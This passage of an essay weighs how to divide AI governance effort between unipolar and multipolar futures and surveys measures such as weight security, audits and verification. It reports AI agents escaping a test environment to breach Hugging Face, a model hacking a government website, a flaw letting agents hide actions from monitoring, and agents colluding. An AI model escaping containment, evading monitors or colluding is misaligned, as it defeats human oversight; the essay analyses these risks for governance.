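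He assumes that the difficulty of problems varies over several orders of magnitude and has little to do with how valuable they are to solve. If there are about as many problems that take 10 to 100 days as problems that take 100 to 1,000, solving the second group takes ten times as much work and yields roughly the same benefit. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher inferred the same law in 1978 from the history of science, in which first-rate discoveries came at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States followed a similar pattern, although Cotton-Barratt notes that it may have other causes.

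With logarithmic returns, leverage is the share of the stakes that each doubling of effort secures. If the total effort is 1, the benefit of a split is, apart from a constant,

w × ln x + (1 − w) × ln(1 − x),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A little more unipolar work now adds w ÷ x per unit, and taking that effort from multipolar work costs (1 − w) ÷ (1 − x) per unit. At the best split neither change is worth making, so the two are equal, which happens when x = w. The best shares of effort are the weights themselves.

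John Kelly found the same rule for gambling in 1956. In his horse race, a gambler divides all their money among the horses and reinvests the winnings after every race. *Phase transitions in optimal strategies for betting* (2020) shows that their wealth grows fastest in the long run if the share they bet on each horse equals its chance of winning. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) points out that the best shares don't depend on the payouts. A higher payout multiplies the gambler's winnings by the same factor whatever they bet, so it only adds a constant to the logarithm of those winnings. In governance, however, higher stakes make every doubling of work more valuable. Someone who applied Kelly's rule unchanged to governance would match effort to the scenarios' probabilities and overlook stakes and leverage.

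The best division of effort depends as much on the shape of the returns as on the weights. The table gives the best split for weights of 70 and 30 per cent under different assumptions.

| How the benefit grows with effort | Best split |
|---|---|
| In proportion to effort | 100/0 |
| With the square root of effort | 84/16 |
| With the logarithm of effort | 70/30 |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 60/40 |

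Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that progress, roughly measured by the number of first-rate contributors, followed a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones. AI governance is a young field, so the scenario with more weight may deserve a share of effort larger than its weight.

The logarithmic rule also breaks down when effort is close to zero, because it treats giving a scenario no effort as infinitely bad. In practice, some general work on AI policy is useful in either scenario. If that work is as valuable in each scenario as spending a tenth of the budget on it, a scenario with a weight below about 8 per cent should get no dedicated effort.

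Measuring leverage is harder than choosing a formula. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, spending on medical research grows by 3 per cent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. At those rates, spending doubles about every 23 years and each doubling adds about 14 months of healthy life. Nobody has comparable data on what AI governance work achieves, let alone separate data for each scenario, so a planner who claims that leverage is three times higher in one scenario is relying on judgement.

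### What a wrong split costs

Since the weights are so uncertain, it helps to know how much a mistake costs. Under logarithmic returns, the benefit of the best split minus the benefit of the chosen one is

loss = w × ln(w ÷ x) + (1 − w) × ln((1 − w) ÷ (1 − x)).

Information theorists call this quantity relative entropy. It is zero when the shares match the weights and positive otherwise. To convert it into money, note that multiplying the whole budget by some factor adds the logarithm of that factor to the benefit, however the planner divides it. A badly divided budget therefore does as much good as a smaller, well-divided one, and the share wasted is

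1 − e^(−loss).

If the true weights are 70 and 30 per cent and the planner splits evenly, the loss is 0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6, or about 0.082, and the planner has wasted about 8 per cent of the budget. The table gives other cases, with the unipolar share first.

| Chosen split | True weights 100/0 | 70/30 | 50/50 | 30/70 | 0/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 8% | 0% | 8% | 50% |
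| 70/30 | 30% | 0% | 8% | 29% | 70% |
| 95/5 | 5% | 28% | 56% | 78% | 95% |

Small errors in the weights waste little of the budget. An even split wastes 2 per cent if the true weights are 60 and 40, and the waste roughly quadruples when the error doubles. Overconfidence wastes more than caution. A planner who splits the budget 95/5 when the true weights are equal wastes 56 per cent of it, while one who splits it evenly when the true weights are 95 and 5 wastes 39 per cent.

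The strongest argument for dividing effort equally is that it minimizes the worst-case waste. If only one scenario matters, the planner wastes whatever effort went to the other. An even split wastes at most half of the budget, while any other split could waste more. This argument holds even if the two scenarios are not equally likely or equally important.

### How far the argument goes

The even split's guarantee is valuable only to a planner who takes the extreme cases seriously. In the previous section's example, the evidence allowed any probability of a unipolar outcome from 20 to 70 per cent. If stakes and leverage are equal, an even split could waste up to 18 per cent of the budget across that range. Putting about 44 per cent of effort into unipolar scenarios and 56 per cent into multipolar ones would waste at most 12 per cent. Ruling out the extremes therefore favours a slightly uneven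 split, and a range centred further from 50 per cent would favour a more uneven one.

*Distributional Robust Kelly Gambling* (2018) gives a similar example for a gambler who knows the odds only roughly. With the least favourable odds in the range, ordinary Kelly bets lost money, while bets designed for the worst case still made some. But if the gambler's best guess was right, the worst-case bets grew the gambler's money more slowly.

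A planner who wants the highest expected benefit has no reason to move from a best guess towards an even split just because the guess is uncertain. Suppose the true weights are equally likely to be 90/10 or 50/50. Any split then has the same expected benefit as it would if the weights were known to be 70/30, so 70/30 is best. It wastes about 10 per cent of the budget on average, compared with 15 per cent for an even split.

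The guarantee also measures waste as a share of the budget, which treats wasting half the budget as equally bad in both scenarios. If each doubling of effort is worth three times as much in a unipolar outcome, wasting half the budget there does three times as much harm. To minimize the largest possible loss of value, the planner should give unipolar work about 68 per cent. If the odds are even and the planner instead wants the highest expected benefit, unipolar work should get the 75 per cent calculated earlier. An even split would waste about 12 per cent of the budget in that case, which would not be disastrous but would be hard to defend if the planner believed the estimate of leverage.

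### Minimax regret

The guarantee is an example of minimax regret, a more general rule for choosing without probabilities that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the choice that would have been best with full knowledge. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

The economist Charles Manski has argued that this rule often favours a mix of options over a single one. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), he imagines a fatal disease that infects everyone. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment saves either everyone or no one. If it gives each treatment to half of the population, it is certain to save half. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either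 policy.

Minimax regret picks the half-and-half policy, and it can do the same for governance even if returns are constant. Suppose that spending the whole budget on unipolar work is worth A if the outcome is unipolar, that spending it all on multipolar work is worth B if the outcome is multipolar, and that neither programme helps in the other case. If unipolar work gets a share x, the regret is A × (1 − x) in a unipolar outcome and B × x in a multipolar one. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which gives

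x = A ÷ (A + B).

If A and B are equal, the best split of effort is even. Under the expected-benefit rule, all the effort would go to whichever scenario had a slightly larger weight.

This formula does not include probabilities. If A and B are both 100 and new evidence raises the chance of a unipolar outcome from 50 to 95 per cent, minimax regret still recommends an even split, with an expected benefit of 50. Putting all effort into unipolar work would have an expected benefit of 95. A planner who has no idea of the odds loses nothing by using this rule, but one who has spent years studying compute shares, research feedback and nuclear deterrence would be ignoring what they had learned.

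Minimax regret can still respond to evidence that rules possibilities out. Manski describes a school district whose pupils complete an average of 2.7 years of high school under the current curriculum. The district knows only that a new programme will produce an average between 0 and 4. If returns are constant, the share of pupils who should get the new programme under minimax regret is the largest possible gain divided by the width of the range, (4 − 2.7) ÷ 4, or 32.5 per cent. After a year, 90 per cent of those pupils have completed a grade, which narrows the range to between 0.9 and 3.9 years and raises the share to 40 per cent. The share then rises to 50, 70 and 100 per cent as more results come in.

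This kind of learning needs a series of similar cases, and there may be only one transition to transformative AI. Also, half of the patients with X-pox can survive, but half of the world can't have a good unipolar outcome while the other half has a good multipolar one. Manski recognises this limit in climate policy, where governments can vary their rules but everyone shares one atmosphere. In AI governance, dividing the effort means being half-prepared for whichever outcome arrives. That may be worth half as much as full preparation, or more if returns diminish, but it may also be worth nothing. For example, if a system for verifying a treaty and a system for auditing a national project each need 60 per cent of the budget to work, neither will work if the budget is split evenly.

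A result from finance also seems to support equal division. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises a proof by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal about an investor who has a best guess about the returns on N assets but doesn't trust it. As the investor allows for larger errors in that guess, the safest portfolio approaches 1/N in each asset. Keeping money in the bank is just another option, so great uncertainty isn't a reason to keep all of it there.

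The proof assumes that the investor is about equally unsure of every asset and dislikes risk. One reader asked why someone who can't tell the assets apart shouldn't put everything into one picked at random. The reason seems to be that spreading the money makes the result less variable, which doesn't matter to a planner who only wants the best expected outcome. The recommended share also depends on how many options the investor lists, so listing programmes raises the same problem as listing outcomes.

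### Robust decision making

A planner can look for a split that is acceptable across a wide range of weights instead of searching for the best one. If acceptable means wasting no more than 10 per cent of the budget under logarithmic returns, an even split qualifies when the true weight of a unipolar outcome is between 27 and 73 per cent. A 70/30 split favouring the unipolar scenario qualifies from 48 to 89 per cent, and a 95/5 split only from 82 to 100. The even split covers the widest range of the three, but a planner confident that the weight is above 48 per cent should prefer 70/30.

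This is a simple version of robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents it as a way to choose when the future is too hard to predict. The method grew out of arguments there in the 1980s about computer models of combat. When a British task force set sail for the Falklands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The fighting was weeks away and both sides' forces were known, but the modellers declined, saying their models were for insight rather than prediction.

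Conventional analysts first agree on the probabilities and then rank the options. Analysts who use robust decision making start with a proposed strategy and test it against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions that make it fail, revise it to cope with them, and test it again. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. The analysts can still use probabilities, but they ask how likely a future would have to be for a different strategy to be better.

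RAND researchers used the method to compare carbon taxes alone with a combination of carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they tested the policies in 1,611 futures consistent with the previous 50 years of data. Taxes alone did best if climate damage was small and new technology spread easily. The combination did better in most other conditions, and was only slightly worse when it lost. Someone who thought taxes alone were slightly more likely to be the best policy could therefore still sensibly choose the combination.

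The scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, told in full in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), could serve as a small set of test futures for AI governance. They show how a single measure can succeed in one future and backfire in another. In "Decentralised Mayhem", a research group removes the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model in December 2027, and automated hacking then overwhelms shops, logistics networks and local governments. The major powers ban the publication of such models only afterwards. An earlier ban might have prevented much of this. In "Big AI", however, restrictions on open models help a few firms take control of the market. An analyst would look for the conditions that separate these two futures, and then for a version of the ban that does tolerably well in both, perhaps one that also guarantees smaller firms access to the closed models.

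Gruetzemacher and colleagues reached a similar view after running their AI race games, and they recommend governance proposals that can cope with many trajectories. But the climate researchers had a tested economic model to run, and nobody has one for the balance of power after transformative AI. Five scenarios are also far fewer than 1,611. Analysts still have to choose which futures to include and how much failure to accept, and the ranking of strategies can change with the definition of robustness. The method's main advantage for a divided field is that people who disagree about the odds can often agree on where a plan would fail.

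### One organisation and the whole field

The logarithmic rule applies to the total effort that everyone puts into each scenario. A small organisation barely changes those totals, so its own returns are close to constant, and it should usually concentrate on the scenario where the next unit of effort is worth more. That value is the scenario's weight divided by its current share of the field's effort.

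Suppose the weights are equal but three-quarters of the field's effort goes to unipolar outcomes. The next unit of effort is worth 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.67, in unipolar work and 0.5 ÷ 0.25, or 2, in multipolar work. A think tank with 1 per cent of the field's budget should therefore put all of it into multipolar work. Splitting the budget evenly to match the weights would do a third less good.

Once the field's shares match the weights, an extra unit of work is equally valuable in both scenarios, and organisations can specialise in what they do best. Suppose two institutes specialise in different scenarios, and each can produce 100 units of work a year on its own scenario or 50 on the other. If both divide their time evenly, each scenario gets 75 units. If both specialise, each scenario gets 100. The field is equally balanced either way, but specialising produces a third more work.

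In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws the same distinction between the field's portfolio and individual contributions, for work that pays off sooner and work that pays off later. He thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, which is roughly how long a book takes to have an impact, so a project like that keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. A person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it may still be the right choice after this discount. In choosing between unipolar and multipolar work, someone who is three times as productive on one should switch to the other only if the next unit of effort there is worth more than three times as much.

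Specialisation goes wrong if every funder chooses the same scenario. If ten equal funders all weight the scenarios at 60 and 40 per cent, and each gives everything to the heavier one, the lighter one gets nothing. They would do better if six funded the heavier scenario and four the lighter, but to do that each has to know what the others are funding, and Ord notes that the full portfolio of work is hard to see.

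The funders may also disagree. Suppose seven give a unipolar outcome a weight of 55 per cent and three give it 20 per cent, for an average of 44.5 per cent. If each divides its own money according to its own weights, the field's spending will match that average. If each backs only the scenario it considers more important, unipolar work gets 70 per cent, because seven funders slightly favour it. Funders who can't coordinate may therefore do better to split their own grants, even though they lose some of the benefits of specialising.

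A large funder or a national government can't treat the field's totals as fixed, because its own spending changes them. Suppose a ministry pays for most of the AI governance work in its country, and its foreign counterparts aren't preparing for that country's domestic problems. The ministry then faces diminishing returns on its own spending, and should divide its budget much as the whole field would.

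## Governance measures that help in both scenarios

Some measures help whether one actor dominates or several compete, so their value depends less on weighting the scenarios correctly. Advocates could claim this for almost any measure, so a planner needs a way to test the claim.

### Sorting the measures

A planner can assess whether a measure would help or do harm if one actor dominated, and whether it would if several competed. A measure that helps in both scenarios is worth funding almost regardless of how likely each one is. If it helps in one and does no harm in the other, its share of the budget should depend on the weight given to the scenario where it helps. If it helps in one and does harm in the other, the planner has to work out how likely the first scenario must be for the benefits to outweigh the harm.

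Whether a measure helps can change over time. An audit of the leading project may be valuable while the project still needs other people's consent and worthless once it no longer does, so the second column of the table covers both the run-up to dominance and what follows. The last column includes any unwanted effects a measure has on which scenario occurs.

| Measure | If one actor dominates | If several compete | Possible harm |
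|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Stops criminals and factions from stealing the dominant system | Slows the spread of dangerous models | Preserves the leader's gap and hides its progress |
| Outside audits | Can expose hidden loyalties and weak controls in time to fix them | Show rivals that a developer is taking precautions | Leaked secrets; false reassurance |
| Disclosure of capabilities and plans | Warns others that a lead is growing | Corrects false beliefs about who is ahead | Helps rivals copy; may intensify a close race |
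| Safeguards against insiders | Make it harder for a few people to seize the dominant actor | Stop a faction from capturing one of the powers | Slower military command |
| Incident channels between states | Little use after dominance | Make an accident less likely to start a war | Cover for a deliberate attack |
| Verification tools | Let outsiders check that a project keeps to its charter | Let rivals check that others keep an agreement | Give whoever runs them power over everyone else |
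| Cyber and biological defences | Protect people from terrorists | Also protect states from one another | May shield an aggressor from retaliation |
| Alignment research | Makes a takeover by the dominant AI less likely | Lowers the cost of caution for every developer | Gives a tyrant more obedient AI |
| Research on cooperation between AI systems | Helps if the actor runs many AIs with different goals | Makes failed bargains less likely | AIs may collude against people |

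Every measure in the table could do some harm, so none passes the strictest version of the test. The planner then has to judge how large the harm is and whether another measure can offset it.

### Security of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of protection in a 2024 RAND report. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs, one at level 3 can stop criminal syndicates, and one at level 5 can withstand a state that makes it a priority target. In *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and weights, the speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were around levels 2 and 3.

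*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for level 5, meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would sit in enclaves with no connection to outside networks, critical operations would need two people's approval, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave. If the weights filled 2 terabytes and only 1 gigabyte a day could get out, a thief would need 2,000 days to copy them. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Secure buildings and new chips take years to produce, so laboratories that wait for an emergency will be too late.

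Companies probably can't reach level 5 security alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that it requires government help, including counterintelligence support, and that companies invest too little in security because much of the benefit goes to the public. Even basic precautions have been weak. Former OpenAI employees told reporters that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, The Indian Express). In October, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. By then, OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

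Security against criminals and terrorists is useful in both scenarios, but security against rival states is less neutral because it protects the leader's advantage. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind the best American ones. A rival that stole the newest weights could close most of that gap.

Protecting the weights doesn't preserve the whole gap, though, because rivals have other ways to catch up. One is distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. In September, American security agencies said that Chinese companies were doing this to US frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* claims that new safeguards cut the success rate of attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning from 54 per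 cent to 0.2 per cent in the company's own tests, but rivals can still train on the answers that customers see. Rivals can also steal discoveries about algorithms. RAND lists 44 ways to do this, and these discoveries are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across many people and files.

Tight security also hides a laboratory's progress from rival states. Barnett and Scher point out that states can deter one another through threats of sabotage only if security is strong enough to keep AI from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see inside. Rivals couldn't see inside a laboratory with level 5 security, so they might assume the worst and attack while they still could. A planner who supports strong security should therefore also give rivals another way to learn what the laboratory is doing.

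### Audits inside the laboratory

Outside auditors could supply some of that information. They need access to models that a company uses only internally, because a developer could use such a model to speed up its research, or a faction could use it to take power, long before any customer had access to it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. The companies had no veto over the report, but they could withdraw silently, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations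 with companies affected some of its decisions, such as which redactions to contest.

A later pilot is better evidence that audits find real problems. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks in July and August. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. The public saw only a broad summary of the 61-page report.

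OpenAI has since agreed to let in four outside groups. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says that six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

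Critics say this falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and choose which staff Apollo's researchers talk to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pledge remains unmet but welcomes the assessments because nobody forced OpenAI to accept them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links the assessments to its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

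Laws could make such access permanent. The proposed FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, covers outside audits, transparency and incident reports, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Another bill would give the National Security Agency at least 30 days to review powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill's sponsor argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan support for rules on frontier models, but calls their timing uncertain because different parties will control Congress and the White House.

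The wording of these bills matters. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order powerful systems slowed or shut down. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

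Audits are useful in both scenarios as long as someone can make the developer act on the findings. Several competing companies may accept audits because regulators and customers insist on them, but a dominant actor could dismiss the auditors. The main risk with several competitors is that auditors might pass one company's secrets to another. OpenAI tries to limit this risk by keeping the audit work on site.

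### Disclosing capabilities and plans

Public disclosure reaches more people than an audit but gives them less information. A developer could publish how capable its best internal model is, how much computing power its next training run will use, and what safeguards it has prepared. Other states would then have a chance to notice a growing lead while they could still bargain with whoever holds it.

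In late 2026, OpenAI published one such measure, which shows how its models have improved on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore have a large lead that this measure doesn't show.

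OpenAI also wants companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would require structured safety documents before a company continued any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Neither proposal is binding, and the threshold proposal doesn't say who would enforce it.

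In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, openness can backfire if rivals discover that they are almost level and a small lead is likely to win the race. Disclosure can also help followers copy the leader. A developer can reduce that danger by publishing what its model can do but not how it was built. The developer could also share the most sensitive details with a regulator in confidence, although that gives the regulator's government an advantage over others.

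### Safeguards against insiders

A group that wants to seize power with AI needs control of the systems, and separation of powers makes control harder to get. Suppose each official has a 10 per cent chance of approving a plotter's request. If the plotter needs approval from three officials in separate institutions instead of one, and they decide independently, the chance of success falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Real plotters appoint allies beforehand and choose whom to approach, so the protection is weaker than in this example.

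The draft level 5 standard already includes dual authorisation for critical operations. The standard is meant to stop spies, but a company could use the same controls to stop an executive from secretly giving a model new loyalties. However, high security can also make a coup easier. If only 20 people may enter the enclave, nobody else is in a position to notice something wrong, and all 20 depend on the same employer.

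Employees who see problems at AI companies need a safe way to report them. OpenAI employees complained to senior leaders and the board about weak security for years, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. A protected route to an outside regulator would have given them another option. A package of AI bills that House members introduced in April includes support for whistleblowers, but Congress had not passed it by late November.

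Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, which would replace some of the restraint that soldiers and officials provide now. But if the head of state decides which orders are illegal, the safeguard fails when it is most needed. If the AI decides for itself, a misaligned system could disobey legitimate commands by claiming they are illegal. A court could decide disputed cases, but an army under attack can't wait for a hearing, and a government may fear that a rival's AI will refuse fewer orders than its own. Rivals could reduce this fear by adopting the same limits, if each could verify that the other had done so.

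Nobody knows how well these safeguards would work in a real coup. METR and Redwood found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions, so limits that seem strict may fail in practice. The case for insider safeguards is still strong in both scenarios. They matter most if the organisation they protect becomes dominant, but even in a multipolar world it would be dangerous for a dozen conspirators to control a nuclear power.

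### Incidents and agreements between states

AI systems can now cause international incidents without anyone intending it. One of OpenAI's models hacked an Australian government website, an incident disclosed after the Hugging Face breach (ITPro). If the website had belonged to a hostile state's military, its officers might have suspected a deliberate attack. The direct channel that the United States and China agreed on in November would let one side explain such an incident before the other retaliated.

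A phone call to say that an intrusion was an accident helps only if a government that attacked deliberately would be less likely to make it than one that had caused an accident. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an intrusion was deliberate. The other government would certainly call after an accident, and would also call, claiming an accident, after half of its deliberate attacks. After a call, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 18 per cent. If both sides also had to share logs, and only 10 per cent of attackers could fake them convincingly, the chance would fall to about 4 per cent.

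The channel also has to be fast. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident to the American government. By then, a crisis with another country could be over or out of control. Other forums could carry warnings between more countries. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) studied 1,041 policy documents from international bodies and found that those bodies' priorities were converging, including on security cooperation, but agreeing on priorities is much easier than setting up a round-the-clock contact point.

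Incident channels are of little use once one actor dominates. They help in both scenarios only if a multipolar period comes first, because an avoidable war during that period could determine who dominates or whether anyone survives.

Verification tools are more likely to help in both scenarios. These could include chips that prove what code they have run, records of large training runs, and inspections of data centres. In a multipolar scenario, rivals could use them to check that nobody was breaking an agreement, and in a unipolar one, outsiders could use them to check that the leading project was following its charter. Barnett and Scher's open research questions for a halt to AI development include which computing power needs monitoring and how to monitor known computing power.

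Commercial chips aren't ready to support treaty verification. Thiergart and colleagues want chips to have a built-in identity and verify that they run only authorised code, and both features could also help with verification. But they report that commercial designs don't protect against physical attacks. This is a serious gap because the state under inspection owns the building and can take the chips apart. Changing chip designs takes years, so governments may want to fund the research before they agree on a treaty.

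Verification tools also create risks. A complete register of a country's data centres would help inspectors, but an attacker could use it to choose bombing targets. If one government controlled the monitoring system, it could learn its rivals' plans while hiding its own. Both risks would be smaller if governments shared control of the system and its records revealed only whether a rule had been broken.

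### Defences against attack

Better computer security protects hospitals and power grids from criminals in both scenarios. In a multipolar world, it also makes a first strike less tempting. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a follower five days behind the leader would survive a ten-day attack if its defence time were cut from six days to four. Better defences therefore make dominance less likely, which a planner who hopes for a well-run singleton might see as a drawback.

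OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says defenders have a temporary advantage, because they can use advanced AI to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. But a fix protects only the machines on which it is installed. If defenders find 90 per cent of flaws in time but install the fixes on only 70 per cent of machines, a given flaw on a given machine still has a 37 per cent chance of being open to attack. Governments may get more protection from paying hospitals and water companies to update their systems than from funding another tool that finds flaws. Senate appropriators have sought more money and staff for the American agency that helps these organisations.

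Barnett and Scher doubt that investment in biological defence can keep up, because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. This is a reason not to rely on defence alone, but it doesn't make early detection or protective equipment useless. These measures are also hard to use against anyone, so they come closer than most to passing the strict test. An exception is a defence so good that a state could release a pathogen without fear for its own people.

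### Alignment and cooperation research

In 2021 a member of an online community that funds and studies AI safety asked what its members should do if takeoff turned out to be slow and multipolar. The member had clear priorities for a fast, unipolar takeoff but far fewer ideas for the alternative. One alignment researcher replied that alignment research was a top priority in both cases, citing the "alignment tax", the extra time, money or computing power needed to make an AI safe.

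A low tax makes a careful developer more likely to win a race for dominance and, where there are many developers, makes it more likely that all of them take care. For example, if each developer has a 90 per cent chance of taking care when the tax is low and a 30 per cent chance when it is high, a lone developer is three times as likely to take care under the low tax. With five independent developers, the chance that all of them take care is 59 per cent under the low tax and 0.2 per cent under the high one.

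The researcher also warned against waiting for a slow takeoff to reveal the solution. People can have faulty software in front of them and not know how to fix it, and even after someone finds a fix, the rest of the industry may take years to adopt it. The questioner agreed that technical work was important but thought its content should change. A slow takeoff favours work on the neural networks that companies build over more abstract theory. It may also make the technical problem easier, because it allows more than one attempt, but make coordination harder.

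Alignment research is one of the measures most likely to help in both scenarios, but it doesn't replace the safeguards above, because a dictator also needs AI that does what its operators want. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, safer technology can also tempt cautious states into using it too soon.

Research on cooperation between AI systems would help mainly in multipolar scenarios. It could make bargains between rival AI powers more reliable, for example by finding ways for systems to prove their intentions. A single dominant actor would have no rival to bargain with, though it might still run many systems that have to work together.

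The same research could help AI systems cooperate against the people supervising them. Mother Jones reports that after the Hugging Face breach, in which many agents worked together, one investigator said there were no good ways to oversee agents in such groups. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes tests in which teams of models try to contact agents they should be isolated from, which may show whether the barriers hold. Researchers can reduce the danger by focusing on agreements that people can inspect, and supervisors can use monitoring systems with unrelated designs, which are less likely to collude.

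### When a measure for both scenarios comes first

A measure that is moderately useful in both scenarios can have a higher expected value than one that is very useful in only one. The following scores are invented, and assume that each measure costs the same and that the stakes are equal in both scenarios. The last three columns show each measure's expected value at different probabilities of a unipolar outcome.

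| Measure | Value if unipolar | Value if multipolar | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of internal models | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Charter for a single project | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Treaty between rivals | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| A measure that backfires among rivals | 12 | −4 | 0.8 | 4 | 7.2 |

The audits rank first at even odds, although they are worth much less than the charter in a unipolar outcome and much less than the treaty in a multipolar one. They remain first while the chance of a unipolar outcome is between 40 and 60 per cent. Below 40 per cent the treaty ranks first, from 60 to 67 per cent the charter does, and above 67 per cent the measure that backfires does. Funding both the charter and the treaty would guarantee a value of 10, but at twice the cost. The pair would be better value than the audits only if each were worth more than 12 in its own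 scenario.

These thresholds depend on the stakes and costs. If twice as much is at stake in a unipolar outcome as in a multipolar one, the charter becomes better than the audits when the probability of a unipolar outcome exceeds 43 per cent, instead of 60. If the audits cost one and a half times as much as the other measures, they are worth only 4 for the same money, and at least one of the charter and the treaty is better than the audits whatever the probability.

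The result also depends on the audits working equally well in both scenarios. If a dominant actor is likely to ignore the auditors, the audits might be worth only 4 in a unipolar outcome. The audits, the charter and the treaty would then each have an expected value of 5 at even odds, and at any other odds either the charter or the treaty would have a higher expected value than the audits.

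## Governance measures that change which scenario comes about

A government that merges its AI companies into a single national project prepares for a unipolar outcome but also makes that outcome more likely. Fixed weights don't account for this effect because they assume that the odds stay the same however the planner divides effort between the scenarios. They can also become self-fulfilling. Suppose a funder starts with equal weights and pays for a campaign that raises the chance of a unipolar outcome from 50 to 70 per cent. The funder will then conclude that unipolar work deserves more money, and might give some of it to the same campaign.

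### Separating the two effects

Let p be the chance of a unipolar outcome before a measure and q the chance after it, and let U and M be the values of a unipolar and a multipolar outcome. The measure is worth

(q − p) × (U − M) + q × (gain if unipolar) + (1 − q) × (gain if multipolar).

The first term is the effect of shifting the odds, and the rest is the effect within each scenario. For example, a measure might raise the chance of a unipolar outcome from 40 to 50 per cent, improve a unipolar outcome by 6 points and improve a multipolar one by 2. Its effect within the scenarios is then 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 points. If, without the measure, a unipolar outcome is worth 40 points and a multipolar one 60, the shift in the odds subtracts 0.1 × 20 = 2 points, so the measure adds 2 points overall. If a unipolar outcome is instead worth 60 and a multipolar one 40, the shift adds 2 points, and the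 measure adds 6 overall.

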